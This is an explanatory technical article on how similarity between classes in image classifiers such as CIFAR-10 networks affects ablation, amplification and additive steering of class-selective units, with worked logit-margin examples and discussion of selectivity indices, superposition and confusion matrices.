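# Confusion between similar classes in image classifiers and its effect on interventions on class-selective units

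## Class-selective units, interventions and classes that look alike

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or truck. It contains hundreds or thousands of units, small components that each output a number for a given picture. Some units output clearly higher numbers for pictures of one class than for pictures of the others. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, call these units class-selective. They remove the units or scale their output to find out whether the network relies on them to recognise the class.

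The effect of amplifying class-selective units varies a good deal with the pair of classes. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) took a small network trained on ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and amplified the units selective for a class other than the one in the picture, to make the network answer with that class. This worked in 78 per cent of attempts when the picture showed a vehicle and the intended answer was an animal. It worked about half the time between two animals or two vehicles, but no setting they tried worked for airplane to automobile or ship to truck. They attribute these two failures to overlap, since the units that respond to airplanes also respond to automobiles. This is plausible, but the lowest overall rate, 36 per cent, was for pictures of animals with a vehicle as the intended answer,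 and animals and vehicles look nothing alike. Similarity between classes seems to be only one of the factors that matter, and isolating its effect requires care about what a unit is, what an intervention does to it and what counts as success.

### From activations to a predicted class

A picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. These classifiers are usually built from convolutional layers, in which each unit is a filter, a small pattern of weights that slides across the grid and measures how well each local patch matches the pattern. Most such networks then set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. The unit's activation for that picture is the average of the resulting map of responses. In a fully connected layer, each unit is a single neuron, and its activation is its single output.

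The last step is simple arithmetic. The classifier that Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained on the same ten classes condenses each picture into 512 activations, from which a final layer computes ten logits, one raw score for each class. The logit of class *k* is

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{k,i}\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of unit *i*, $w_{k,i}$ is the weight that connects it to class *k*, and $b_k$ is a constant. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing their order.

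The ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, called the margin. Suppose a picture gets a logit of 4.0 for cat and 3.5 for dog. The margin is 0.5, so cat is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as probable as dog. An intervention that raises the dog logit by more than 0.5 relative to the cat logit changes the prediction to dog, unless a third class now has a higher logit. Raising both logits by 3 leaves the margin unchanged.

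### How selective is a unit?

The most common yardstick comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience. One computes the unit's average activation for each class over a set of test pictures, takes the highest of these averages, $\mu_{max}$, and compares it with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

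$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the index ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average activation for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class.

The table gives the average activations of an invented unit, A. Its highest average is 5.0, for dog. The other nine add up to 7.2, so their mean is 0.8, and the index is (5.0 − 0.8) / (5.0 + 0.8) = 0.72. Unit A's average response to cats is 70 per cent of its response to dogs, though most people would call it a dog unit. Unit B has the same index, but the label "dog unit" fits it much better.

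| Class | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| cat | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| horse | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| deer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| frog | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| bird | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| truck | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| airplane | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| automobile | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| ship | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Selectivity index** | **0.72** | **0.72** |

The index can hide a strong response to a second class because it averages that class with all the classes that barely activate the unit, and the problem gets worse as classes are added. A unit that responds equally to two classes out of *C*, and to nothing else, has an index of (*C* − 2)/*C*, which is 0.8 with ten classes and 0.998 with a thousand. Real networks contain units of roughly this kind. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, an early network with a thousand classes, using a version of the index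 that can score a unit for any class. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". They also objected to the use of averages. The most selective units they examined missed many pictures of their preferred class, responded to many pictures outside it, or did both, and a comparison of means conceals this.

Chouman and colleagues ran into the same difficulty using a different selectivity formula, based on entropy. Filter 81 in the last convolutional layer of their network had a selectivity of 0.92 for dog and 0.31 for cat. A search for "filters associated with cat" therefore returned it, and amplifying the filter strengthened dog more than cat. Early in their work, a request to turn a picture of a dog into a cat sometimes raised the probability of dog.

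### What an intervention can establish

Selectivity is a correlation between a unit's activation and the class in the picture, and the network may not use it. A dog-selective unit's activation may reach the dog logit through weights close to zero. Or a unit may respond to grass, which is common in pictures of horses, while the network identifies horses by other means. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, described how neuroscientists test for this problem, which is to damage the component and see what fails. They found that "cat neurons" were no more important to overall performance than neurons with no obvious preference, which is a reason not to rely on selectivity alone. Someone who wants to audit or repair a classifier also needs to know what will happen when they change a unit, and correlations alone don't show this.

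Three interventions recur in this literature. All three change activations as the network processes an image, without changing the trained weights.

**Ablation** removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero for every image. When Morcos and colleagues fixed units at their average activation instead of zero, their networks lost more accuracy, so the size of an ablation effect depends partly on the replacement value.

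**Amplification** multiplies a unit's activation by a factor greater than one. Chouman and colleagues used factors from 10 to 100, which probably push the activation far outside its range on ordinary pictures. Amplification has no effect on a picture for which the unit's activation is zero.

**Additive steering** adds a fixed amount to a unit's activation, or shifts many activations at once along a chosen direction. It can activate a unit that was inactive. Chouman and colleagues edited faces this way in a separate image-generating network, moving each selected component by two standard deviations.

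An experiment that removes class-selective units supports a different conclusion from one that activates them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls a component **necessary** for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and **sufficient** if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Experiments on class-selective units mostly test a looser kind of sufficiency, which is whether changing the chosen units is enough to produce the target class while the rest of the network keeps running.

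Neither property implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common mistake in which researchers change a set of components, see the output change and conclude that they have found *the* mechanism, although changing other components might have had the same effect. If amplifying eight units changes a prediction from cat to dog, those units can be used to control the prediction, but the network may still recognise real dogs well without them.

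Similarly, a small drop in accuracy after ablating one unit is weak evidence that the network doesn't use what the unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pointed out that when several units carry the same information, removing any one of them has little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant.

**Specificity** is the most important requirement for classes that look alike. An intervention is specific to a class if it affects that class and leaves similar classes largely unaffected. The comparison has to include something beyond the two classes being contrasted, because with only two classes, any set of neurons that shifts the decision will look specific to the class it favours. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) makes this point, although its subject is the detection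 of cognitive impairment from speech.

How specific an intervention appears also depends on which other classes one checks. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), removing 2 per cent of the channels in one layer, chosen for their link to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class in a thousand-class network and hardly changed accuracy on other classes. This shows real specificity, but the broader evaluation compared each target with a randomly drawn class, and a random draw from a thousand will seldom be another spider. A harder test is whether the same channels also help the network to recognise tarantulas. An average over unrelated classes could easily hide an effect on similar ones.

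### CIFAR-10 and the confusion matrix

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a public dataset of 60,000 colour images, each only 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 images in each of ten classes. Researchers usually train on 50,000 images and test on the remaining 10,000. Four of the classes are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck) and six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse). Chouman and colleagues, among others, add this grouping for analysis; the dataset's labels do not include it. An experiment that tries to turn every class into every other has 90 source–target pairs, of which 42 are within a category (30 among the animals and 12 among the vehicles).

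To see which classes a network mixes up, one tabulates its answers in a confusion matrix. Each row holds the pictures of one true class, each column the pictures that received one predicted class, and the diagonal holds the correct answers. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has a small example, a network trained on four of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested on 150 pictures of each:

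| True class | Predicted automobile | Predicted truck | Predicted cat | Predicted dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 134 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| truck | 103 | 13 | 21 | 13 |
| cat | 20 | 2 | 60 | 68 |
| dog | 7 | 1 | 47 | 95 |

The network labelled more cats as dogs (68) than as cats (60). Of its 298 errors, 220 (about 74 per cent) confused classes in the same category, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

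Some of that confusion comes from unequal class sizes rather than visual similarity. The network mistook 103 trucks for automobiles but only 2 automobiles for trucks, largely because the textbook's training set had 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of each other class. Cats and dogs had equal numbers of pictures, so the network's confusion between them is better evidence that they look alike.

The confusion between cats and dogs persists in a much stronger network. Gogulapati's classifier got 708 of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, and its two most common errors were labelling dogs as cats (67 pictures) and cats as dogs (66). These two kinds of error, out of 90 possible kinds, account for nearly a fifth of its mistakes. An even spread would put about eight errors in each kind. The figures come from a single training run, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

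### Two senses of within-category confusion

"Within-category confusion" can refer to two different findings, which writers sometimes conflate. The first is the misclassification of unaltered images, such as a cat classified as a dog, which a confusion matrix counts. The second is an outcome of an intervention on class-selective units. For example, amplifying the automobile units on a picture of an airplane may leave the prediction unchanged, an intervention meant to produce "cat" may produce "dog", or ablating the dog units may also reduce accuracy on cats.

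Shared visual features are a likely reason that classifiers confuse similar classes and that an intervention on one class's units can affect another class. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) traced part of a CIFAR-10 network's ordinary cat–dog confusion to one pattern, an edge between black and orange regions, which occurs on the coats of some cats and some dogs. The network confused the two animals less after a further round of training that left out cat and dog pictures with that pattern. A unit that responds to such an edge would be active for both classes, so amplifying it would affect both.

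Still, frequent ordinary errors between two classes suggest, if anything, that interventions between them will succeed. A network that often mistakes cats for dogs gives many cat pictures nearly equal logits for the two classes, so the margin between the logits is small and a slight intervention should flip the prediction. However, the units available for the intervention may raise the cat logit almost as much as the dog logit. The difficulty of flipping a prediction between similar classes therefore depends on the size of the margin relative to the difference between the effects on the two logits.

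## How shared features decide whether an intervention works: a worked model

When each logit is a weighted sum of activations, simple arithmetic gives an intervention's effect on the margin. The arithmetic is exact for the last convolutional layer of the networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), because that layer's averaged activations feed the logits directly. It is only approximate for units further from the output.

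### How each intervention changes the margin

Let the margin be the target logit minus the source logit. It is negative before the intervention, and the target can win only if it becomes positive. Suppose an intervention changes the activation of unit *f* from $h_f$ to some new value $v$ and leaves every other unit alone. The target logit changes by $(v - h_f)\,w_{target,f}$ and the source logit by $(v - h_f)\,w_{source,f}$, so the margin changes by

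$$\Delta m = (v - h_f)\,(w_{target,f} - w_{source,f})$$

Amplification sets $v$ to $\alpha h_f$ and additive steering sets it to $h_f + \delta$, which gives

$$\Delta m_{multiply} = (\alpha - 1)\,h_f\,(w_{target,f} - w_{source,f})$$

$$\Delta m_{add} = \delta\,(w_{target,f} - w_{source,f})$$

Ablation sets $\alpha = 0$ in the first formula. If the intervention changes several units in the same layer, their effects on the margin add.

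Amplifying a unit can fail to produce the target class for two reasons. First, the source and target classes may weight the unit almost equally, so even a large change in its activation barely changes the margin between them. If the source class has the larger weight, amplification shifts the margin further toward the source class. Second, the unit may be silent, with zero activation on this picture, so amplifying it has no effect.

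Selectivity scores measure activations but not weights. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how active a unit in a language model is and how much it contributes to its layer's output. A unit can be strongly connected but rarely active, or often active with little effect.

### A picture of a dog and three units

The following invented network has three classes and three units. The last column gives the activations for one picture of a dog.

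| Unit | Weight for dog | Weight for cat | Weight for truck | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 2 |
| snout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| wheel | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 |

The dog logit is 1.0 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The next table gives all three logits after interventions on the same picture.

| Intervention | Dog | Cat | Truck | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.8 | 2.1 | −1.0 | dog |
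| ablate snout | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | dog |
| ablate fur | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | dog |
| ablate fur and snout | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |
| multiply fur by 10 | 20.8 | 18.3 | −10.0 | dog |
| multiply wheel by 50 | 2.8 | 2.1 | −1.0 | dog |
| add 3 to wheel | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | truck |

Suppose someone wants the answer "cat", sees that the fur unit responds strongly to cats, and multiplies its activation by 10. The cat logit rises from 2.1 to 18.3, but the dog logit rises more, from 2.8 to 20.8. Cat's margin over dog therefore goes from −0.7 to −2.5, and the probability of cat falls from 33 per cent to 8 per cent. Filter 81 in the network of Chouman and colleagues probably caused the same problem.

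These three units cannot put cat ahead of dog at any activations of zero or more, because none of them has a larger weight for cat than for dog. Suppose the model also has an ear unit with weights of 0.2 for dog, 0.9 for cat and 0 for truck. If its activation on the picture is 0.1, the margin starts at −0.63, and each increase of 1 in the factor multiplying that activation adds 0.07, so the prediction flips once the factor exceeds 10. On a second dog picture, with an ear activation of 0.5 and everything else the same, any factor above 2 is enough. On a third, where the ear unit's activation is 0, no factor works.

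The network classifies all three pictures as dog, yet the same intervention on the same unit gives three different results. So if a test uses only one picture per pair of classes, its result depends on the picture as well as the pair. Chouman and colleagues found 25 pairs for which the intervention failed at every factor up to 100. When they tried another source picture with the same filters, it succeeded for five of these pairs.

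The wheel unit, by contrast, separates the two classes very well, because its weight for truck exceeds its weight for dog by 1.5. But its activation on this picture is zero, so multiplying it by 50 changes nothing. Adding more than 3.8 / 1.5, or about 2.5, to the activation raises truck's score above dog's.

### Multiplying, adding and the size of the change

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues that scaling an activation keeps its sign and adapts to the input, whereas adding the same constant everywhere ignores differences between inputs and can damage performance. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) found that scaling a few activation vectors was often enough to switch a model between a right and a wrong answer. Both papers studied language models, where the scaled quantities are seldom exactly zero. Zeros are common in an image classifier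 with ReLU, so multiplication can strengthen a feature only if the network has already detected it in the image.

Ablation has the same limitation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that zeroing a feature changes the network's internal state by an amount equal to the feature's activation, so zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. If ablating a "dog unit" leaves accuracy on trucks intact, the unit may have been inactive on trucks, in which case we can't infer its weight for that class from the result.

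Adding avoids the problem of silent units, but the effect of adding a given amount, such as 3, depends on the unit's scale, which is arbitrary. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that one can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's answers. If we rescale the wheel unit this way so that its activations are ten times as large, its weights for truck and dog shrink to 0.12 and −0.03. Adding 3 then moves the margin by 0.45 instead of 4.5, which is far too little. Multiplying the unit's activation by a factor has the same effect before and after the rescaling. Added amounts are therefore comparable between units only when researchers express them relative to each unit's own scale, such as its standard deviation or its maximum on ordinary inputs.

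In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), researchers set features of the older language model Claude 3 Sonnet to multiples of their maximum observed activation. Interesting effects typically required values outside the observed range, usually between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the output typically became nonsense. The researchers suspected that large values were necessary because they changed one feature at a time, whereas ordinary inputs activate several related features together. The same would apply to a classifier, since a real truck moderately activates many vehicle units and an intervention on one unit has to compensate for the others.

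A very large factor also changes what the experiment tests. As α grows, the contributions of the untouched units become negligible, and the logit of class *k* approaches

$$z_k \approx \alpha \sum_{f \in S} w_{k,f}\,h_f$$

where *S* is the set of amplified units. The original margin has dropped out. If at least one of these units is active, the winner is whichever class gets the largest sum from them at the strengths they happen to have on this picture. The small margin between cat and dog is thus an advantage at a factor of 2 or 5, but it hardly matters at 100. And the target has to beat every class. Amplified cat units can defeat dog and still produce "fox", if the network has such a class.

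### Redundancy

Leavitt and Morcos's warning about single ablations applies whenever units are redundant, meaning that several carry evidence for the same answer. The invented network still predicts dog after the fur or snout unit is ablated alone, but ablating both removes all the evidence. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this pattern in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where removing some pairs of units hurt performance more than the two single removals combined.

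Ablating fur reduces dog's lead over truck by 3.0, ablating snout reduces it by 0.8, and ablating both reduces it by 3.8, the sum of the two. The surprising result appears only in the prediction, because the prediction changes only when a lead reaches zero. Reporting margins can therefore reveal a redundant unit that measuring accuracy would miss.

Probabilities are a poor substitute for margins because they flatten out near 0 and 1. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) illustrates this with an example of dividing an output among its inputs. An input of 100, passed through a function that levels off at 1, raises the output by 0.5 and is credited with the whole increase. Adding a second input of 100 hardly changes the output, so each input is credited with 0.25. Before the function is applied, the first input's contribution is 100 in both cases.

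The replacement value matters too. Suppose fur has an average activation of 1.33 over all pictures, and take a picture of a truck with activations 0, 0 and 2. The truck score is 2.4 and the dog score is −0.6. Setting fur to zero has no effect, since it was already zero. Setting it to its average raises it by 1.33 and shrinks truck's lead from 3.0 to 1.0. This may partly explain why Morcos and colleagues lost more accuracy when they fixed units at their averages than at zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value as a dose and places zeroing and averaging on a common scale. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zeroing typically takes a network outside the states it encountered in training, although for a ReLU unit that is often inactive, zero by itself is an ordinary value.

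### Shared features and superposition

A unit can contribute to two classes for different reasons. The fur unit contributes to both cat and dog because both animals have fur. It detects a single feature, so a finer analysis would not split it into cat fur and dog fur. Changing the classifier's prediction from dog to cat therefore requires finding other features.

A unit may also respond to unrelated features, as Gale and colleagues' unit for maypoles and chainsaws seems to. A common explanation is **superposition**, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activation across the units. Because there are more features than units, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the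 others.

The same overlap weakens interventions. In this model, the target and source classes each have one feature, whose directions have length 1 and overlap *c* (the cosine of the angle between them). The network reads each feature along its own direction. Adding δ along the target's direction raises the target reading by δ and the source reading by *c*δ, so the target reading rises by δ(1 − *c*) relative to the source reading. With an overlap of 0.9, the step must be ten times as large to have the same effect as with no overlap.

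Whether the interference does harm depends on which features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of three features in a layer of two units, with directions 120 degrees apart. If a picture has only one of the features, the readings for the other two are negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and the result is exact. If all three are equally present, they cancel, and the layer's activations are zero, just as they are for an empty picture. An intervention that adds cat features to a picture of a dog may create a combination that was rare in training, and training puts little pressure on a network to prevent interference between features that rarely occur together.

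But a unit can respond to two features without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the units, both units respond to both features and no information is lost. Changing one unit alone then affects both features, but changing both units in the right proportion affects only one of them.

This bears on a study of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) showed it 500 drawings of coloured shapes and found units that responded to several features, such as one for both circles and squares. They took this as proof of superposition, but a rotation would produce the same result. They also reported that pairs of features with a higher "superposition" score were confused more often, though they call the correlation weak. The score is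 doubtful evidence about sharing because it adds up each unit's preference for either feature, so a unit that responds only to red counts as much towards the pair red–square as one that responds equally to both.

Lack of room is in any case an unlikely reason for a strong overlap between cat and dog. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the largest overlap that any arrangement of *d* directions in *m* dimensions must contain:

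$$\max |c| \ge \sqrt{\frac{d - m}{m\,(d - 1)}}$$

The last convolutional layer of Chouman and colleagues' network has 128 filters. If that layer stored 1,000 features (an invented number), the bound would be about 0.08. Trained networks may well pack their features less efficiently than this, but crowding forces only slight overlaps. When two classes overlap heavily, a shared feature such as fur is a more natural explanation than crowding.

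### What the model leaves out

Many experiments intervene on units further from the output. In Chouman and colleagues' network, each filter of the last convolutional layer passes 16 values, one for each position in its map, to a layer of 256 units, and only that layer feeds the logits. For such filters, the weights in the margin formulas stand for the combined effect of all later layers. Where a later layer sets negative values to zero, this effect differs between pictures and changes with the size of the intervention, so a weight estimated from a small change may be badly wrong for scaling by a factor of 100.

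Because of variation between pictures, multiplying a unit's average activation by its average downstream effect can also mispredict the average effect of ablating it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a formula for the error, and for a feature that is rarely active the error can be larger than the prediction itself.

Layer normalisation affects interventions on units more than batch normalisation does, though both rescale activations. Batch normalisation, which Chouman and colleagues' network uses, normally relies on stored averages after training, so it acts as a fixed rescaling that can be absorbed into the weights. Layer normalisation, common in language models, divides by the spread of the current activations, so multiplying one unit by 100 shrinks all the others, and removing a unit enlarges the rest.

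Finally, units interact. We can add a later backup unit to the invented network that outputs snout minus half of fur, or zero if that is negative, and contributes 0.6 times its output to the dog logit. On the dog picture it outputs zero, so ablating it alone has no effect and it looks irrelevant. But ablating fur switches it on, and the dog logit falls to 1.4 instead of the 0.8 that the linear model predicts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that in language models, measurements on an intact network can fail to distinguish such dormant backups from components that do nothing. It searches for backups by checking which components have a larger effect when ablated after the main components have been removed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found compensation in image models after removing whole blocks of layers. Disturbances of equal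 size did not reproduce it, so the compensation depended on what the blocks had computed.

### Predictions for similar and dissimilar classes

For a similar pair such as cat and dog, usually the margin is small and the target's units are active on the source picture. Amplification should then work at moderate factors if the chosen units, taken together, have larger weights for the target than for the source. If their combined effect favours the source, no factor above 1 will help.

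When two classes are dissimilar, their weights differ a great deal, and the main risk is that the target's units are inactive. Amplification should work well on pictures that weakly activate some of these units and fail completely on the rest, while adding a suitable amount should work on both. Inactive units could also explain the low success rate from animals to vehicles in Chouman and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that the network encodes animals more redundantly. That would give the animal a larger initial lead, which a large enough factor should overcome, whereas no factor can activate wheel units whose activation is zero. Repeating the experiment using addition instead of multiplication would help distinguish between these explanations.

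The logits also help diagnose why an intervention failed. If the target's units are inactive, no logit changes. If the two classes share the units, both logits rise together, and if a third class depends on them more strongly, its logit overtakes both. Chouman and colleagues blame overlap for the two vehicle pairs on which the intervention failed at every setting. Finding that both logits rise together in those pairs would support their explanation.

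Removing units that similar classes share should push mistakes towards dissimilar classes, while removing units that distinguish similar classes should push mistakes towards those similar classes. Without the fur unit, which dog and cat share, dog loses 3.0 of its lead over truck but only 0.2 of its lead over cat. Without the snout unit, it loses 0.8 of its lead over truck and 0.5 of its 0.7 lead over cat. On pictures of cats, removing the snout unit lowers the dog logit more than the cat logit, so ablating "dog units" of this kind could make the network better at recognising cats.

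## Measuring overlap between classes without intervening

These predictions depend on which units two classes share. A researcher can learn some of this without intervening on the network, by comparing the activations that images of each class produce or by counting how often the network confuses the two classes.

### Comparing average activations

Chouman and colleagues compared the ten CIFAR-10 classes in the last convolutional layer of their network, which classified 84.66 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For each class, they averaged the activation of each of the layer's 128 filters over the test pictures. This gives every class a profile of 128 numbers. The similarity of two profiles *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, if we treat each profile as an arrow in a space of 128 dimensions:

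$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_f a_f\, b_f}{\sqrt{\sum_f a_f^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_f b_f^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two classes activate the filters in the same proportions, and 0 if no filter is active for both. Doubling every number in a profile doesn't change the cosine.

| Classes compared | Pairs | Mean cosine | Most extreme pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| two vehicles | 6 | 0.86 | automobile and truck, 0.92 (highest) |
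| two animals | 15 | 0.85 | cat and dog, 0.97 (highest) |
| a vehicle and an animal | 24 | 0.72 | airplane and frog, 0.59 (lowest) |

The network was trained on only the ten class labels, with no information about which classes were animals. Chouman and colleagues also link this pattern to the class pairs on which their interventions failed. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because their lowest success rate was for turning animals into vehicles, and those profiles are the least alike.

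They call the profiles selectivity scores in one place and class averages in another. Class averages seem more likely, because their printed selectivity formula gives a filter the same score for all ten classes, which would make all the profiles identical and every cosine 1. The averages apparently cover all the test pictures, including those the network misclassified. A cat mistaken for a dog probably produced dog-like activations and still counted towards the cat profile, so such errors may have raised the 0.97 slightly.

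### Why all the cosines are high

Activations after ReLU are never negative, so the cosine between two profiles can't be negative, and even unrelated profiles usually have a high cosine. Two lists of 128 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. The average cosine of 0.72 between vehicles and animals is therefore no evidence that the two groups share features.

Suppose the fur, snout and wheel units have average activations of 2, 1 and 0.2 on dogs, 2, 0.4 and 0.2 on cats, and 0.3, 0.2 and 2 on trucks. The cosine similarity is 0.97 between dog and cat and 0.26 between dog and truck. Adding 1 to every average, as might happen if all three units also responded to plain edges, raises these to 0.99 and 0.75, although the differences between the classes' averages stay the same.

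A common remedy is to subtract the average profile of all classes before computing the cosines. Chouman and colleagues do not report cosines computed this way, but their published means allow a rough estimate. If we scale the ten profiles to equal length and treat all classes in a category alike, the mean cosine falls from 0.86 to about 0.37 for two vehicles, from 0.85 to about 0.16 for two animals, and from 0.72 to about −0.40 for a vehicle and an animal.

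The two categories are still clearly separate, but two typical animals are now only slightly similar. This is partly because six of the ten classes are animals, so the average profile is closer to theirs. Cat and dog still have a high similarity of roughly 0.8, so a result for cat and dog may not hold for frog and horse, even though both pairs are within-category.

The cosine also depends on each filter's arbitrary scale. Making the wheel unit's activations ten times as large, with its weights reduced to match, would raise the original cosine between dog and truck from 0.26 to 0.68. Batch normalisation probably limits this problem within Chouman and colleagues' network, but comparing cosines from different networks is riskier.

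Counting the filters selective for each class avoids some of these difficulties. Chouman and colleagues report 24 filters selective for deer and between 29 and 57 for each of the other nine classes. These counts add up to at least 313, but the network has only 224 filters, so some filters must be selective for more than one class. The counts do not show which classes share filters.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found a similar grouping in CLIP, which had not been trained on the CIFAR-10 labels. They plotted CLIP's final representations of CIFAR-10 pictures using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map. Most classes formed separate clusters, but dogs, cats, horses and deer partly overlapped. The researchers interpreted this as a hint of superposition, but animals that simply look alike would produce the same map. Because t-SNE distorts distances,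 the map also doesn't reliably show how strong the overlap is.

### Neuron paths in a vision transformer

Average activations count a unit for being active, even if it doesn't affect the answer. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead compared classes by the neurons that seemed to influence the answer most. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and passes them through a stack of layers that exchange information between patches. Their main comparison used ViT-B-16, which has 12 layers, with 3,072 neurons in the part of each layer they examined.

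For every picture, they built a path of one neuron per layer, starting at the input. At each layer they added the neuron that gave the path so far the highest "joint attribution score". To compute the score, they scaled the chosen neurons together from zero up to their actual activations in 20 steps, and measured at each step how sensitive the probability of the correct class was to them. With $h_n$ for the activation of the chosen neuron in layer *n* and *p* for that probability, the score is

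$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_n h_n\Big) \int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial p(\alpha h)}{\partial h_l}\, d\alpha$$

The score resembles the total change in probability as the neurons go from zero to their actual values, but the formula multiplies each activation by the sensitivities of all the chosen neurons instead of only that neuron's own. The largest model's average score was 1.009, although a probability can change by at most 1. The score is therefore safer to use for ranking neurons than for measuring their effect.

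Wang and colleagues then took 50 pictures of each of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a large public dataset, and counted how often each neuron appeared in the paths for a class. They compared classes by the cosine between these tables of counts. Using non-negative numbers raises the cosine less here, because most of the counts are zero. Fifty paths of 12 neurons can fill at most 600 of a table's 36,864 entries, and two classes with no neurons in common have a cosine of 0. Neurons that appear in the paths of nearly every class would still raise all the cosines.

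To check whether similar classes use similar neurons, Wang and colleagues picked three classes at random and showed examples from the 5 per cent of classes with the most similar counts and the 5 per cent with the least similar. They judged by eye that the most similar classes tended to be close in meaning and the least similar distant. They also gave examples from three other models.

This agrees with the CIFAR-10 cosines, though the network is of a different kind and has a hundred times as many classes. But they didn't measure closeness in meaning numerically or compare the result with chance. ImageNet takes its classes from a hierarchy of word meanings, so they could have tested whether the cosines follow that hierarchy. Without such a test, the result is suggestive, but it is hard to tell how strong the relationship is or how many exceptions it has.

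### Confusions that run mostly one way

The cosine similarity of cat to dog equals that of dog to cat, so it can't be used to tell whether a classifier's errors between two classes run mostly in one direction. The textbook network's errors between trucks and automobiles ran almost entirely one way, while Gogulapati's classifier confused cats and dogs about equally in both directions.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured this imbalance in people and networks, using existing data in which both had sorted degraded pictures into 16 categories. The 12 types of degradation included lower contrast, rotation and added noise. The data included about 83,000 human answers, and the networks were three standard convolutional ones and several trained on degraded pictures.

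For each pair of classes A and B, Caglar and colleagues compared the share of A pictures labelled B with the share of B pictures labelled A. "Breadth" is the fraction of the 120 pairs in which the two shares differ at all. "Strength" is the average size of the difference in those pairs.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.712 | 0.535 |
| Strength | 0.042 | 0.141 |
| Errors that went to the three most common wrong answers | 41% | 63% |

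People showed small imbalances in many pairs, while networks showed larger ones in fewer pairs. Errors were also concentrated on particular answers. For example, ResNet-152, a standard network, overused "dog" for pictures with one kind of distortion and "bottle", "chair" and "clock" for pictures with another. Much of the imbalance therefore seems to depend more on which answers a network defaults to when a picture is hard to read than on how alike two classes look.

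The result for strength is more convincing than the one for breadth. Each person tested individually had a strength between 0.024 and 0.043, compared with 0.121 to 0.154 for the standard networks and those trained from scratch on distorted pictures. Breadth counts every difference, however small, so it grows with the number of answers collected. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the combined human data to the number of answers one person gave, breadth fell to about a third, close to the figure for individuals.

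The same problem affects the comparison with 15 newer models. Vision transformers had a breadth of 0.469, against 0.923 for people, but each class had about 308 answers from people and only 77 from each model, which probably explains some of the gap.

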